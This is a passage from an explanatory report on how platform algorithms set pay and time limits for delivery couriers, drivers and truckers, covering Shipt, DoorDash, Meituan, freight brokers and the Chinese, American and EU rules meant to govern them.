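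Calacci and Pentland also estimated hourly pay by dividing each day's pay by the time between the first and last delivery. On 35 percent of these shifts, pay before tips and expenses was below the state's minimum wage. The estimate is rough because it counts time spent on breaks and other apps, which makes hourly pay look too low, and leaves out work before the first delivery, which makes it look too high.

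The calculation for each order is strong, but the 41 percent is less certain as an estimate for all of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers. Organizers recruited the participants during a campaign against V2, and people whose pay had fallen had more reason to join. Coworker.org's report, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, gives the same percentage for 213 workers, but it isn't independent confirmation because it draws on the same collection of screenshots.

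Shipt could truthfully have told its workers that average pay per order had risen. But the workers needed months of work with a researcher who could write the necessary software to learn whose pay had fallen.

### When a tip replaces the platform's money

Tips matter a great deal to these workers. On V2 orders, they received an average of $10.48 in tips and $13.58 from Shipt. But 26 percent of all orders in the sample had no tip, so workers could not count on one.

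Between May 2017 and September 2019, the American delivery platform DoorDash used customers' tips to cover pay that it had already guaranteed. It showed the courier a guaranteed amount, G, before they accepted an order. If the customer tipped t, the company's own payment was

DoorDash's payment = the larger of $1 and G − t

Restaurant Hospitality (2025) describes the $1 minimum. With a guarantee of $10, the rule works like this:

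| Customer's tip | DoorDash pays | Courier receives |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $3 | $7 | $10 |
| $9 | $1 | $10 |
| $12 | $1 | $13 |

The first $9 of any tip did not change what the courier earned. According to the New York Attorney General's statement, quoted by Courthouse News, DoorDash told customers at checkout that couriers would "always receive 100 percent of the tip". This was true in a narrow sense, because a courier did receive a $3 tip, but DoorDash then paid $3 less itself, so the tip in effect went to the company.

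The practice led to a class action and a state investigation. In February 2025, DoorDash agreed to pay $16.75 million to New York couriers. Claims Journal (2025) reports that about 63,000 people were expected to benefit and that customers placed more than 11 million orders during the period. The payment averages roughly $266 per person, or about $1.50 per order. DoorDash maintained that it had represented its pay properly and said it had not used the model since 2019.

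The settlement also requires DoorDash to disclose its pay model and to make sure that tips don't affect what the company contributes, Restaurant Dive reports. The second condition protects couriers more than a promise to pass on every tip would, because a pay algorithm can lower the platform's own payment when there is a tip, without deducting anything from the tip. Suppose an offer shows the courier the total including the tip, and the courier will accept $9 for the job. Software that looks for the lowest acceptable offer would have the platform pay $9 when there is no tip and $6 when the tip is $3. The courier would receive the whole tip but still earn only $9. To prevent this, the platform has to calculate its own payment without using the tip.

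### How fast couriers shortened everyone's limit

Chinese platforms gave couriers a time limit for each order, and the limits kept getting shorter. The former station manager in Renwu's investigation said that the longest time Meituan allowed for a 3-kilometer delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. In October 2019, a Beijing courier for Ele.me, Meituan's main rival, was given 30 minutes for a 2-kilometer delivery. His shortest limit for that distance had previously been 32 minutes.

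The platforms predicted delivery times from data on past orders. Meituan's model included how long couriers took to reach each floor of a tall building. Freelance couriers who missed the limit by a minute lost half their fee. One Meituan courier delivered a meal on time but lost half his earnings because a glitch recorded him as late, according to The Jakarta Post's *Battle the algorithms* (2021).

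Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which couriers raced to meet a target and the system then lowered it the next time. A Meituan engineer told Renwu that the algorithm's details were a trade secret, so the following example uses an invented rule.

Suppose five couriers take 28, 30, 32, 34 and 36 minutes to deliver similar orders, and the software sets the limit at the average, 32 minutes. The two slowest couriers speed up to 32 minutes to avoid a penalty. The average falls to 30.8 minutes, which becomes the new limit, so three couriers have to speed up. If this continues, the limit approaches the fastest courier's time, 28 minutes, without any manager having to choose it. If the fastest courier achieves that time by breaking traffic laws, the others will eventually have to break them too. One Shanghai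 courier told Renwu that he rode against traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time.

Speeding saves couriers little time. At China's legal limit of 25 kilometers per hour for electric bikes, 3 kilometers takes about 7 minutes, and riding at 40 saves less than 3 minutes. A slow kitchen or a crowded elevator, which the courier can't control, can delay an order by far more than that.

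Limits fell partly because the system learned from couriers and partly because better routes and bundles save time. In *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, Huang (2020), an accounting professor in Hong Kong, also cites the growing number of couriers but considers machine learning the more important cause. Managers were also involved. Meituan sent the station manager three notices to speed up between 2016 and 2019, and in 2016 the company's founder publicly praised its 28-minute deliveries as a good use of technology. Because the company wanted shorter times, this was mainly a social failure of alignment, in Korinek and Balwit's terms, rather than a malfunction.

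Renwu's investigation links the time limits to accidents, citing Shanghai police figures that show a courier was killed or injured roughly every two days in the first half of 2017. The couriers' accounts make the link very plausible. The accident counts can't show how large the effect was, because the number of couriers was also growing quickly.

### China's rules on delivery algorithms

The platforms responded within about a day of the investigation's publication in September 2020. Sixth Tone reported that Meituan promised couriers an eight-minute buffer and that Ele.me said it would stop penalizing late deliveries by couriers with good records. Ele.me also let customers offer an extra five or ten minutes, which critics saw as making customers responsible for the couriers' safety.

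In July 2021, Chinese regulators told food delivery platforms to assess couriers by a middle value rather than the "strictest algorithm", and to relax their time limits. In the example of the five couriers, a limit set at the median would stay at 32 minutes after the two slowest sped up, whereas the average kept falling. But couriers who fear a penalty will try to arrive early. If everyone slower than 30 minutes sped up to 30 to be safe, the median would also fall to 30, and the cycle would start again. A middle value slows the cycle but may not stop it as long as the data come from couriers who are hurrying to beat the limit.

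Article 20 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on March 1, 2022, requires platforms to improve their algorithms for assigning orders, pay, working hours, rewards and penalties, and to protect workers' legal rights, according to China Briefing's *China’s Sweeping Recommendation Algorithm Regulations in Effect from March 1*. It sets no minimum delivery time or maximum penalty, so an inspector would have trouble showing that a platform had broken it. Nearly three years later, Zhengzhou Evening News (2025) reported that couriers still often exceeded the 25-kilometer limit at busy times.

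The changes of 2025 and 2026 are more specific. In December 2024, Meituan began replacing fines with points for freelance couriers in Quanzhou, and it has since extended the system nationwide. Couriers lose points for late deliveries and gain them for punctual ones. Those with too few points must take training or temporarily stop accepting orders. Meituan also reminds couriers to rest after 8 hours of work and logs them out after 12.

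Other measures lengthen the time limit. Since July 2026, an app in parts of Suzhou has recorded couriers' waits at red lights and added them to the time allowed. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) that Meituan, JD and Taobao Flash Sale (formerly Ele.me) have promised trials in parts of Beijing. In Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026), a courier in Tianjin says that 30-minute limits became about 50 minutes in heavy rain.

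When a platform adds the time spent at red lights back to the delivery limit, stopping doesn't make a courier more likely to be late. Couriers paid per order still have a reason to run the light, because they can finish sooner and take another order.

Workers have also gained a formal role in setting the rules. National guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and worker representatives before changing how they assign orders, set prices or estimate delivery times. By November 10, eighteen delivery, ride-hailing, freight and parcel platforms had signed agreements on their algorithms with the official trade union federation. Zhao (2026) reports in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* that the agreements cover more than 25 million workers. Under them, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale no longer deduct any pay for lateness. An economist Zhao interviewed said platforms had carried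 out some earlier reforms only partially and with too little supervision. The federation plans further negotiations in individual cities and a system for checking compliance.

### What is known of the effects

In some of the cities that tried ending fines, late deliveries rose by about 0.8 percent and complaints fell by 12 percent, according to China Ningbo Net's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). The article doesn't identify the cities, give a source for the figures, or explain whether 0.8 percent means percentage points. If the figures are right, ending the fines did customers very little harm, which suggests much of the pressure on couriers was unnecessary.

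One courier told the outlet that he no longer panics at red lights. Another said the change made little difference to him because he was usually on time. He said he would prefer an extra 5 or 10 minutes per order.

Late deliveries can still cost couriers money under the new systems. Suspended couriers lose their income until the suspension ends. Taobao Flash Sale pays bonuses to couriers whose service scores are high enough, and late deliveries lower the score. A courier who would lose a 50-yuan bonus by arriving late has the same reason to hurry as one who would pay a 50-yuan fine. But a score covers many orders, so a single delay caused by a slow kitchen matters less than it would with a fine.

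None of these figures measures accidents, although safety was the main reason for the reforms. Because the red-light system started in only parts of Suzhou, the platforms could compare injuries per million deliveries in those areas with the rate in the rest of the city. They could do the same in Beijing once the promised trials are running.

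## How freight platforms price loads for truckers

Truckers usually know more about a job before taking it than couriers do. A freight app lists each load's route, weight, pickup time and price, and a trucker can compare the load with other companies' loads before booking. But truckers rarely see what the customer pays, and software increasingly sets the price they are offered.

### How a load reaches a trucker

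The customer is a shipper, such as a food manufacturer, and the company that hauls the load is a carrier. Large shippers often sign contracts that set a carrier's price for each route. These contracts usually don't oblige the shipper to offer loads or the carrier to accept them. If the contracted carrier turns a load down, the shipper tries backup carriers, which tend to charge more. Shippers can also use the spot market, where they buy transport one load at a time at the current price.

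A broker often arranges these sales. It agrees a price with the shipper, finds a carrier for less, and keeps the difference. If the shipper pays $2,000 and the carrier gets $1,600, the broker keeps $400, or 20 percent, which is similar to a ride-hailing platform's take rate. The broker often promises the shipper a price before it knows what a carrier will charge, so if it has to pay the carrier $2,300, it loses $300.

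Brokers traditionally found carriers by phone and email or through load boards, online lists of available loads. Digital brokers now show loads in an app. According to *Posted Price versus Auction Mechanisms in Freight Transportation Marketplaces* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2021), most let carriers choose their loads, because carriers differ in their trailers and in the cargo and distances they prefer. Some apps post a price, some take bids, and some do both. A carrier that accepts the posted price gets the load immediately. One that bids may earn more, but has to wait for an answer and may lose the load to a lower bid.

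Kim and colleagues simulated these methods using data from the American freight market. Auctions cut the platform's carrier costs by 4 to 5 percent compared with posted prices and left fewer loads without a truck. When carriers could choose between the two, more than 90 percent took the posted price. Some of the savings from auctions probably come from finding carriers that can do the job more cheaply and some from paying carriers less for the same work. The researchers designed all the methods to maximize the platform's profit, so their results don't show whether carriers gain.

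### When the carrier is one person

A carrier is a business that can work with several brokers and sign its own contracts with shippers. If it employs drivers, it sets their wages, so a broker's price affects their pay only indirectly. But Kim and colleagues report that 90 percent of the more than 900,000 for-hire carriers in the United States have six trucks or fewer. Many are owner-operators, who drive their own truck and live on what remains of the price after costs. Economically, they resemble ride-hailing drivers, although they have more time to decide and more companies to choose from.

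An Uber Freight screenshot in Kim and colleagues' paper shows two loads of similar weight leaving the same Georgia town on the same evening. Each involves 327 miles of driving plus 17 empty miles to the pickup, but one pays $1,540 and the other $1,240. Suppose fuel, truck payments and other costs come to $2 a mile, or $688 for the 344 miles. An owner-operator would keep $852 from the first load and $552 from the second, so a 24 percent higher price would raise the owner-operator's income by 54 percent.

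The trucker also has to consider where the load ends. Ride-hailing software estimates the value of a driver's next location when it assigns a trip, but truckers who pick loads from a list have to judge that themselves. To help, the app shows how many "reloads" each load has, apparently meaning onward loads near the destination.

### The broker's pricing problem

Suppose a broker has already agreed to move a load for R dollars and can change its offer to carriers every hour. Let p be the offer and qₜ(p) the chance that a carrier accepts it in hour t. The broker's expected profit is then

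Vₜ = max over p of [qₜ(p)(R − p) + (1 − qₜ(p))Vₜ₊₁]

If a carrier accepts, the broker keeps R − p. If nobody does, the broker tries again an hour later and expects to make Vₜ₊₁.

Suppose the shipper pays the broker R = $2,000, and the broker expects to make Vₜ₊₁ = $100 on the load later if the current offer is not accepted. If carriers accept an offer of $1,600 half the time, that offer is worth 0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $100 = $250 to the broker. If they accept $1,700 70 percent of the time, that offer is worth 0.7 × $300 + 0.3 × $100 = $240. The broker therefore offers $1,600, even though carriers are more likely to accept $1,700.

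The best offer depends on what the broker expects to make by waiting. An hour earlier, the broker expects to make the $250 just calculated if it waits, so it can try a lower price. Close to the pickup time, it may have to hire an emergency truck for $2,500 and lose $500 if nobody accepts. The table assumes the chances of acceptance stay the same.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Value if waiting is worth $250 | Value if waiting is worth $100 | Value if waiting would lose $500 |
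|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 35% | **$337.50** | $240 | −$150 |
| $1,600 | 50% | $325 | **$250** | −$50 |
| $1,700 | 70% | $285 | $240 | **$60** |

The best offer, in bold, rises from $1,500 to $1,700 as the deadline approaches. A trucker who can wait may therefore get a better price, but risks losing the load to someone else. A trucker with a truck payment due tomorrow may have to take the $1,500.

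In practice, brokers don't know these chances. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) explains that brokers rarely experiment with prices, so they have little evidence of how carriers would respond to unfamiliar ones. It proposes software that sometimes gives up immediate revenue to learn what shippers and carriers will accept.

### Uber Freight's published method

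Uber Freight, launched in 2017, has described its carrier pricing in some detail. *Freight Pricing with a Controlled Markov Decision Process* (De Roo, 2021) gives a formula with the same structure as the broker's problem above, except that it minimizes the expected cost of covering a load instead of maximizing profit. Once the shipper's price is fixed, both objectives lead to the same offer. In the example, the expected cost is $1,750 for an offer of $1,600 and $1,760 for an offer of $1,700, which leaves the same expected profits as before, $250 and $240.

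Uber Freight has four to five days on average to find a carrier for a load, but sometimes only three hours. If no carrier books the load in time, staff can call carriers or move the pickup to a later day. Both options cost money, and a delay can also damage the company's relationship with the shipper, so the formula includes an estimate of these costs.

The software learns partly from carriers' bids, which De Roo calls a "useful counterfactual" because they help estimate what would have happened at a different price. A low bid may therefore help lower the posted price for everyone. De Roo also compares prices on the day before Thanksgiving for two otherwise identical loads going in opposite directions between Miami and Atlanta. Carriers in Miami have fewer alternatives, and freight leaving Florida is usually cheaper than freight going in. A platform can thus pay carriers less because they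 have few alternatives, even if its software has no information about them except where the load starts.

The first version of the algorithm sometimes set prices too low. *Reimagining Uber Freight's carrier pricing algorithm to drive better outcomes* (Chong, Ro and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the "optimizer's curse". When software compares many prices using imperfect estimates, it tends to choose one that looks better than it is. In the example, if carriers actually accept $1,600 only 40 percent of the time, the offer is worth $220 and the broker should have chosen $1,700. These errors add up when the software plans over a hundred hourly decisions.

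The newer version looks only a limited number of hours ahead, then estimates the remaining cost from similar past loads. Similarity depends on the pickup and delivery locations, the time and day, and market conditions. Chong and colleagues don't list a carrier's identity or past decisions among these features.

Chong and colleagues tested the new algorithm by switching between it and the old one, after trying part of it in other booking channels. The total cost of covering loads fell by a statistically significant amount, but they don't say how much. They credit smoother prices, which led carriers to book earlier and avoided the steep increases in the last 24 hours. Shippers could gain if Uber Freight passes on the savings. Carriers may gain from planning sooner, but those who used to wait for a last-minute premium probably lose. Chong and colleagues report no figures for carriers' earnings.

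Under this objective, a trucker's pay is only a cost to minimize. Empty miles and time at the loading dock matter only if they cost the company money or make carriers less likely to accept a load. Uber Freight tells carriers that it can pay for detention (delays at a pickup or delivery site), which gives it some reason to consider those delays.

A separate team works on what shippers pay. In its job notice *Applied Scientist III*, Uber Freight asks for algorithms that trade off "gross revenue and net revenue". A lower price can win more loads but leave less profit on each one. As in ride-hailing, the customer's price and the worker's pay come from different calculations.

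### What became of Convoy

Convoy, a Seattle company founded in 2015, was Uber Freight's best-known startup rival. In a white paper on dynamic pricing, Convoy (2021) argued that fixed contract rates diverge from market rates when the market is volatile, so carriers reject more loads and shippers have to pay for backups. The company offered shippers prices that moved with the market, and used machine learning to set those prices and to match loads with trucks.

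Despite its better software, Convoy could not withstand the fall in freight rates after the pandemic, and it stopped brokering loads in October 2023. The logistics company Flexport bought its technology and sold it in 2025 to DAT, which runs one of the largest American load boards. Many brokers can now use the software that Convoy built for its own brokerage.

### Do brokers tailor offers to each carrier?

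The pricing formula can use each carrier's own chance of accepting an offer. As in ride-hailing, the broker would then offer less to carriers that accept most offers and more to choosier ones. Suppose one carrier accepts $1,500 70 percent of the time and $1,600 80 percent of the time, and waiting is again worth $100. The lower offer is worth $380 to the broker and the higher one $340, so the broker offers this carrier $1,500 instead of $1,600. The carrier might accept less because its truck is nearby and the trip costs it little, or because its owner is short of money, and the broker can set the offer without knowing which.

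The broker has to make offers privately to use these estimates, because carriers would otherwise see one another's prices. Uber Freight tells carriers that the price in its app "is the same for everyone". If so, its posted prices aren't personalized, but carriers can still end up with different pay by bidding.

Individual pricing is also older than the apps. De Roo writes that Uber Freight wanted to replace the haggling that arises because brokers don't know what carriers will accept. A broker who remembers that one carrier always settles for $1,500 is already pricing individually, so a posted price that everyone can see may reduce individual pricing.

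Other companies have automated the haggling. FreightWaves' *New XPO Connect tool another step in substituting machine learning* describes a tool that lets a carrier ask for, say, $300 more than the posted price. XPO's software replies with an offer it calculates to be fair, which may be the original one. The reply goes to a particular carrier, but that doesn't show that the offer depends on the carrier's history.

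Infosys says it extended a broker's pricing model to produce "carrier specific" rates on the routes that make up 80 percent of the broker's business. The inputs include the carrier's fleet, the age of the vehicle and details of price negotiations. Transporeon advertises software for shippers that tests prices to learn the "price willingness of individual carriers". Both descriptions come from sales material, which is better evidence that buyers want such tools than of how the tools affect truckers' pay.

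Li's 2024 MIT thesis, *Learning Carrier Choice Models for Load Pricing in Digital Freight Platforms*, develops prices for bundles of loads and varies those prices by carrier and time, but tests them only in a simulation. *Recommend-to-Match with Random Supply Rejections* (2025) uses drivers' different chances of accepting a load to decide which drivers should see it, not how much to offer them. It includes a case study using more than a million past orders from China's Full Truck Alliance.

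No published audit or experiment shows that a freight platform lowers a carrier's offers because of that carrier's past decisions. The vendors' claims make it plausible that some brokers do this.

### Full Truck Alliance and price competition in China

Full Truck Alliance, known in China as Manbang, connects shippers and truckers through the apps Yunmanman and Huochebang. Truckers' best-known complaint about it is that they have to bid against each other, not that it personalizes offers. During a nationwide strike in June 2018, one trucker told Radio Free Asia that Yunmanman had introduced bidding and would "definitely pick the cheapest bid" (*China's Truck Drivers Stage Strike Over Rising Costs, Low Fees*). Thousands were believed to have joined protests in a dozen places (Lau, *Chinese truck drivers, activists warn of more protests*). The protesters also objected to fuel costs and fines.

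When truckers bid for loads, the platform doesn't have to estimate the lowest pay each trucker would accept, because they underbid each other until only one is left. Bidding benefits shippers and can direct loads to trucks that would otherwise drive home empty. But a trucker who underestimates the cost of a trip, or is willing to drive while exhausted, can set the price that others have to beat.

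Chinese officials have repeatedly intervened. In January 2022, the transport ministry summoned Full Truck Alliance and other platforms after truckers complained about higher membership fees and changes to pricing rules. The ministry told them to consult drivers and trade associations at least a month before introducing new pricing rules (MLex, *China's freight transport, ride-hailing platforms urged to protect driver interests, compete fairly*, 2022). That July, it again summoned four freight platforms and told them to make their commissions transparent (TechNode, *China orders four logistics platforms including Didi to fix unfair competition practices*, 2022).

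Commissions have since become more common at Full Truck Alliance. MarketBeat reports that the company charged one on 88.6 percent of orders in the last quarter of 2025, about six percentage points more than a year earlier, and earned an average of 26.3 yuan per order.

At a meeting with Full Truck Alliance in March 2026, truckers called its algorithm a black box. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reports that the company had just added a page to its apps explaining the rules that affect drivers, and promised to keep publishing them. The company also set aside 43 million yuan for 2026 to advance money to truckers whose customers hadn't paid. An advance may matter more to a trucker who is waiting to be paid than a small change in the price of a load.

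Regulators took stronger action against a competitor, Huolala, which also operates as Lalamove. In June 2026, China's market regulator ordered it to stop using algorithms to push freight rates down unreasonably and to limit the share of orders with complex dynamic pricing. Cheng (2026) reports in *SAMR orders Huolala to end unfair business practices* that Huolala also had to refund 120 million yuan (about $17 million) and agreed to cut its average commission from about 11 to 9 percent. The lower commission gives a driver 10 yuan more on a 500-yuan job, but a fall of just over 2 percent in the freight rate would cancel the gain.

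By July, the regulator said Huolala had stopped suppressing rates, according to Ma's *China Fines Seven Major Platforms USD530 Million in First-Half Crackdown* (2026). But MLex's *Lalamove drivers' concerns test China's first algorithm-focused antitrust case* (2026) reported in August that some drivers still complained of low rates, although the company had disclosed higher average prices and driver incomes. The drivers' complaints and the company's figures can both be accurate, as they were at Shipt.

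In January 2026, China's transport ministry and tax authority issued separate rules that forbid freight platforms from using data and algorithms to charge unreasonable fees. The rules apply only to platforms that sign the transport contract with the shipper themselves. Platforms that only match shippers with truckers will have their own rules.

### The American right to see a broker's records

American truckers have a legal right to see what the shipper paid the broker for a load, while ride-hailing drivers often have to reconstruct comparable information from receipts. A federal regulation, 49 CFR 371.3, requires brokers to keep a record of each transaction and lets each party review it. A carrier that received $1,600 could therefore learn that the shipper paid $2,000. The right dates from 1980, according to FreightWaves, but brokers' contracts often require carriers to waive it. A small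 carrier that refuses to sign may lose access to the broker's loads.

Land Line, the magazine of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, reports that truckers find brokers often evade or ignore the rule. Hundreds of truckers protested in Washington in May 2020. The association petitioned the regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), to ban contract terms that make carriers waive the right. The Small Business in Transportation Coalition made a similar request.

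FMCSA responded in November 2024 with a proposal, *Transparency in Property Broker Transactions*. It would require brokers to provide the records that carriers already have a right to review. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA proposes new rules on broker transparency*, brokers would have 48 hours to respond to a request, partly to help settle disputes over service or payment.

The proposal differed from what the truckers' groups had requested, according to CDLLife's *FMCSA’s broker transparency rule pushed to 2026*. James Lamb of the Small Business in Transportation Coalition called it "too little too late" and said it preserved the status quo. Making disclosure a duty could weaken the waivers, since a broker normally can't use a private contract to avoid a regulator's requirement. But the duty would apply only when someone asked for the records, so brokers might still try to make carriers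 promise not to ask.

Truckers argue that they can't negotiate fairly without knowing what the shipper paid. The pricing formula suggests that disclosure could help them even if it came after the job. If carriers became choosier after seeing what shippers had paid for several past loads, and their chance of accepting $1,600 fell from 50 to 45 percent, that offer would be worth only $235 to the broker. The broker would then do better to offer $1,700, if carriers still accepted that 70 percent of the time. But knowing the shipper's price doesn't give a trucker a better alternative, so those who need the load may still have to take $1,600.

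Brokers say the proposal addresses a problem that doesn't exist. They can point out that the carrier agreed to the price, and that a record showing a $400 margin leaves out the broker's overheads and the loads on which it lost money. A carrier could also use the information to go directly to the shipper and offer to do the job for $1,900. Truckers would see that as healthy competition, but a broker that had spent months winning the customer would disagree.

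The proposal drew nearly 7,000 comments, but FMCSA didn't finalize it. On August 27, 2026, the agency sent a revised proposal to the White House for review, according to CCJ's *Broker transparency proposal heads to OMB* (2026). The review is limited to 120 days, which would end in late December (Lindic and Jaroslawski, *Broker Transparency*, 2026). The agency must then publish the proposal and take comments before it can issue a final rule. As of December 2026, carriers still have only the old right, which a broker's contract can require them to waive.

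## Rights to see, explain and challenge automated decisions on pay

Drivers and couriers in Europe have wider rights than American truckers, most of them under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, so drivers can use it without first proving that the platform employs them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds rules specifically for platforms. A directive requires member states to pass laws and doesn't normally bind a company until they do. Most member states missed the deadline of December 2, 2026.

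Suppose Noor, a driver in Amsterdam, gets an offer of €7 for a trip that used to pay about €10. Neither law entitles her to €10, but she can demand information about the €7 offer and, in some cases, human review of it.

### Knowing that software set the pay

Article 15 of the GDPR lets Noor ask whether the platform makes the kind of automated decisions about her that Article 22 restricts. These are decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The platform could reply that €3 on a single trip isn't significant.

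Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain, took this dispute to the Dutch courts. A lower court rejected most of their requests in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them in three rulings on April 4, 2023. According to a news report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*, the decisions the court counted as automated included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and deactivating their accounts. Counting prices makes sense if one considers the whole pay system instead of a single trip, since losing €3 on each of 60 trips would cost Noor €180 a week.

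The European Union's directive leaves less room for this argument. It defines automated decision-making systems by their significant effects on workers, such as those on "earnings, including the pricing of individual assignments". The definition also covers software that only supports a decision, so a platform couldn't escape the rules by having an employee approve each price.

Under Article 9 of the directive, platforms must tell workers about these systems by their first working day, without being asked. They have to name the main factors behind the decisions and the relative importance of each, and explain how a worker's own data or behavior affects the result. Uber's public list of what goes into upfront fares would not be enough, because it gives no weights.

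Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* proposes going further, with a public register of every algorithm that affects how workers get jobs or what they earn. Companies would explain in plain language why they use each algorithm, where its data come from and how much each input matters. Drivers could then compare platforms before signing up.

A company could rate each input's importance as high, medium or low, or publish exact weights. Ratings disclose less to competitors, but also less to drivers. If a register listed the importance of "driver's history" as low, Noor would know that her history affected her pay, but not whether it cost her 10 cents a trip or €3.

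### Getting the data

Article 15 also entitles Noor to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month and free of charge. The 258 British drivers in Binns and colleagues' audit used this right to obtain their Uber records.

The format of the data affects how easily drivers can use it. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the Amsterdam rulings, reports that Uber answered drivers' requests with a general description of their data in a PDF. The court held that a PDF is not machine-readable and gave Uber a month to comply or pay a penalty. A driver with 5,000 past trips can analyze a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but might need weeks to copy the same figures out of a PDF.

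Drivers can also ask for what the platform has inferred about them. According to WageIndicator, the drivers in the Ola case requested their "fraud probability score" and their "earning profile". Such a profile would be worth examining for signs of personalized pay, though its existence wouldn't show that the company used it to set offers.

Noor could use her records to check whether similar trips used to pay €10, and whether her offers fell after she began accepting more of them. She could not see what other drivers were offered for the same trip, because that is their personal data. She might not learn what the customer paid either, since Uber's records for British drivers left this out for about a year.

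The directive also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, according to Lexgo's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*. These prohibitions, in Article 7, don't mention a worker's history of accepting and rejecting jobs, the information a platform would most want for estimating reservation pay.

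### Getting an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR requires companies that make automated decisions covered by Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Amsterdam court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data and profiling in its upfront pay system. According to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, by the EU research agency Eurofound, the court also ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed for this explanation. Eurofound records another ruling against Uber that October, after the company had failed to comply fully.

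In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set a standard for these explanations in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. The case began when a customer was refused a mobile phone contract after failing an automated credit check and wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had reached its result.

According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in enough detail for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. It didn't have to hand over the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have counted as an explanation. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), a law firm's note for companies, likewise advises explaining the algorithm rather than disclosing it.

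The court suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For Noor, an invented answer of this kind could look like this:

| What would have to be different | Offer |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual offer) | €7.00 |
| Noor accepts 50 percent of offers, not 95 percent | €8.50 |
| Her customer rating is 4.9, not 4.7 | €7.00 |
| She is 2 kilometers farther from the customer | €7.60 |

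She would learn from this that accepting so many offers costs her €1.50 on this trip. If Uber's public denials are correct, its answer would show €7 in both of the first two rows. That answer would still be useful, because a false answer to a GDPR request is illegal and a regulator can check it against the software.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that a court can examine the material in closed proceedings.

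The right is weakest where the platform makes little use of the driver's own data. If the software offers every driver nearby the same €7 because most of them will accept it, nothing about Noor explains the low offer. She could argue that the "principles" of the calculation include its objective, so the platform has to reveal whether it was maximizing its margin. But the Dun & Bradstreet ruling concerned a credit score, which is meant to predict whether someone will pay. A pay offer also reflects how much the company wants to keep, and the ruling doesn't settle whether the company has to explain that.

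Article 11 of the directive gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports. They do not have to show that the decision affected them significantly. The platform can explain an ordinary pay offer orally, but it must give written reasons for more serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing to pay for finished work.

### Having a person review the offer

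One exception in Article 22 of the GDPR allows software alone to make decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person affected. A platform that has to price a trip within seconds has a good claim to this exception, but it must still let the worker contest the decision, give their side and have a person intervene.

That person needs the power to change the result. In the Amsterdam case about deactivated drivers, Uber said employees had reviewed the decisions, but Eurofound reports that the court found these reviews only symbolic. Under the directive, Noor could request a review and get a written reply within two weeks. If the platform had violated her rights, it would have to correct the decision or, where that was no longer possible, compensate her.

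A company of Uber's size could afford to have people review pay offers if workers requested reviews for only a small share of trips, although platforms could object that they make far too many offers for people to review. Uber completes 4.1 billion trips a quarter. If workers asked for a review of one trip in a thousand and each review took five minutes, the company would need about 660 full-time reviewers worldwide. Automated requests from drivers' apps could push that number much higher.

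A more serious difficulty is that the reviewer has no standard for judging an offer. If the software priced Noor's 14-kilometer trip as 4 kilometers, the reviewer can find the error and pay her the difference. If it chose €7 because enough drivers accept €7, the reviewer will conclude that it worked as intended. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, review can correct failures of direct alignment, where the software doesn't do what the company wants. It can correct a failure of social alignment only if some other rule, such as a pay floor, requires more than €7.

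Reviews also come too late to affect Noor's choice. She has seconds to accept the offer but may wait two weeks for an answer. If she declines, she loses the trip, and if she accepts, the platform can say that she agreed to the price.

### The €825 million fine

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a €824,990,000 fine on Uber over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. The case did not concern pay. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* explains that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked driving behavior and customer ratings, and automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or their ratings were too low.

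*Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights group on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. It found that drivers had been deactivated without anyone at Uber taking part, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU.

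Uber is appealing the fine, which a spokesperson called disproportionate. The company says that its current policies include human review and that software alone no longer removes drivers permanently, according to DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). The fine is the second largest under the GDPR. It equals $966 million, or about 42 percent of Uber's adjusted operating income for the third quarter of 2026, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

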